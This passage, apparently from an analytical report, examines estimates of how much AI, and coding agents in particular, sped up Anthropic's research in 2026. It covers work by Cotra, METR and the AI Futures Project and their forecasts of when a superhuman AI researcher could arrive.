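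Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods. Because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2- to 3-fold for the gain in methods, which requires a 4- to 9-fold gain in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the required gain in labour towards 10-fold. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure in the staff polls.

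The match is weak support because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Kwa used lines of code to estimate a figure of about 2.5 for the spring. Either researchers became several times more productive in half a year, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR guessed.

Cotra also thinks Anthropic has passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

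The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

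| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing experiments), in a straight line | The recent pace continues, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own gains | The reports are accurate and keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's graph of how much research it has automated | The trend continues to the end | Late 2027 |
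| Research speed-up per ECI point | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to METR's estimate | The estimate is right, and so is the model's structure | February 2027 |

Because the five methods rely on much of the same information from Anthropic, their similar dates are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The straight-line forecast is the most cautious about feedback because it leaves out any further acceleration, but it still assumes that the past year's pace will last. Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research in mid-2027 also uses the company's automation graph.

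The February date deserves the most suspicion. Less than three months before METR's assessment, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. To get the new date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that reached 1.7 by November. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the few remaining futures are a poor guide to what comes next. The true speed-up may also have been below 1.7. The group looked for errors in its model but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the simulated futures to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

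### Would it have happened without a push for agents?

Even if AI did multiply Anthropic's pace by 1.74, an emphasis on agents can't account for all of the speed-up. In 2023 a researcher could already paste an error message into a chat window and get useful help, and general progress would have improved that help anyway. Nobody knows how much of the speed-up ordinary assistants would have supplied, but if it were half, measured in logarithms, they would have multiplied the pace by 1.32 and the emphasis on agents by another 1.32.

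Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Agents seem to have contributed a good deal to this rise. Chat assistants were already available for the last two years of the baseline period, so they can't explain much of it unless they suddenly became far more useful. But the underlying models improved at the same time, and a stronger model makes a better agent even if nobody works on agents in particular.

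It is also hard to imagine an AI company not building coding agents. Its researchers are programmers, they have the models, and they would benefit from agents before selling any. Some emphasis on agents was therefore close to inevitable. The companies had more choice about how strong that emphasis was, including how much they spent on training environments and how much they prioritized coding over other products.

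Anthropic emphasized coding agents more than its rivals did, and its progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for all developers together. This fits the idea that the emphasis sped up its research. The support is weak, though, because both of METR's explanations for the gap concern how the benchmarks measure different companies, and OpenAI's staff also had capable coding agents.

A company could better measure how much agents speed up its research by withholding them from some teams at random. Chan and colleagues recommend running trials that compare people with and without AI, and tracking how researchers spend their time. They acknowledge that the trials take much more effort, and METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI. Such a trial would measure what agents add today, but not how good they would have been if fewer people had worked on them.

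A delay would have mattered more in 2026 than in earlier years because the speed-up was growing quickly. Suppose AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, as in the AI Futures Project's calculation. If agents had been six months behind, the November multiplier would have been 1.2 instead of 1.7. Some of that lead would later disappear, since agents that arrived later would have more chips to run on. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, or 1.7 times in six months. In Greenblatt's formula, that extra compute would make research about 28% faster than it was when the earlier agents reached the same stage.
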